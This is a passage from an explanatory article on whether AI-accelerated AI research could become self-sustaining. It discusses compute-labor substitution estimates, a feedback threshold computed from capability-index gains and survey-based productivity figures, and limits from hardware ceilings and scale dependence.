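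| What counts as an input, besides labor | Estimated σ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Total research computation | 2.58 | Labor can largely replace computation |
| Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Labor can't replace experiments |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution. The results differ because the largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-full-sized experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computation became cheaper.

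Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computation, so they assumed, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of training computation. This keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also fits poorly with Epoch AI's later estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computation that year.

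The choice between the two versions depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If small-scale findings always held at larger scales, researchers could keep their experiments small as models grew, and total computation would be the right input. Findings transfer only partially, so the right version is probably somewhere between the two. AI systems that could extrapolate from small experiments better than human researchers would ease the bottleneck, but Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion don't account for this.

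More recent theory hasn't settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how better AI takes over research tasks that only people could do before, but leaves bottlenecks in experimental computation to future work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computation. They admit this would be expensive, and propose either using AI labor in the experiment or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computation or both.

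### A feedback loop below the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of how strong the feedback is today. Progress can keep accelerating without more chips or people if

return to research × research effort gained from better AI × capability gained from efficiency > 1

For the first factor, they assumed that efficiency and research input both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built on Ho and colleagues' common scale for benchmarks. Tripling the training computation raises a model's score by about 7 points, which makes the third factor 6.5. The second factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each additional point on the index, which is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

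The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

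The 9% is probably too high. It relies on people's own estimates, and the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point over the same range. Also, when engineers work faster, research effort rises by a smaller percentage than their speed does, because research needs computation as well as labor.

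The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of training. If research input still tripled each year, the return to research would be log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Research input may also be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If input is growing faster but progress is not, the return would be lower and the threshold higher.

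Two other measures of AI's contribution are also indirect, because neither measures how much sooner a better model arrives. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code aren't improvements to a model. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

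### Ceilings and new search spaces

A single rate of return hides large differences between kinds of improvement. A kernel can't run faster than its chip allows, however many AI researchers work on it, whereas other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures. Progress could then come in spurts, each ending when the easily checked parts are close to their limits and the remaining parts account for most of the cost.

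Some improvements depend on scale, which further limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training computation to exploit them. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would then stop improving even if its AI researchers kept finding better algorithms. The real dependence is presumably weaker, but estimates of r from years when computation was growing quickly may overstate what research could achieve without that growth.

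Smooth formulas also handle sudden changes of method badly. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish added a small neural network to judge positions, and the program's efficiency jumped. When Erdil and colleagues simulated progress with their fitted model, jumps of that size were uncommon, even though the model allowed for them. The gains from years of tuning the old way of judging positions would have given little indication of how much the new one could add.
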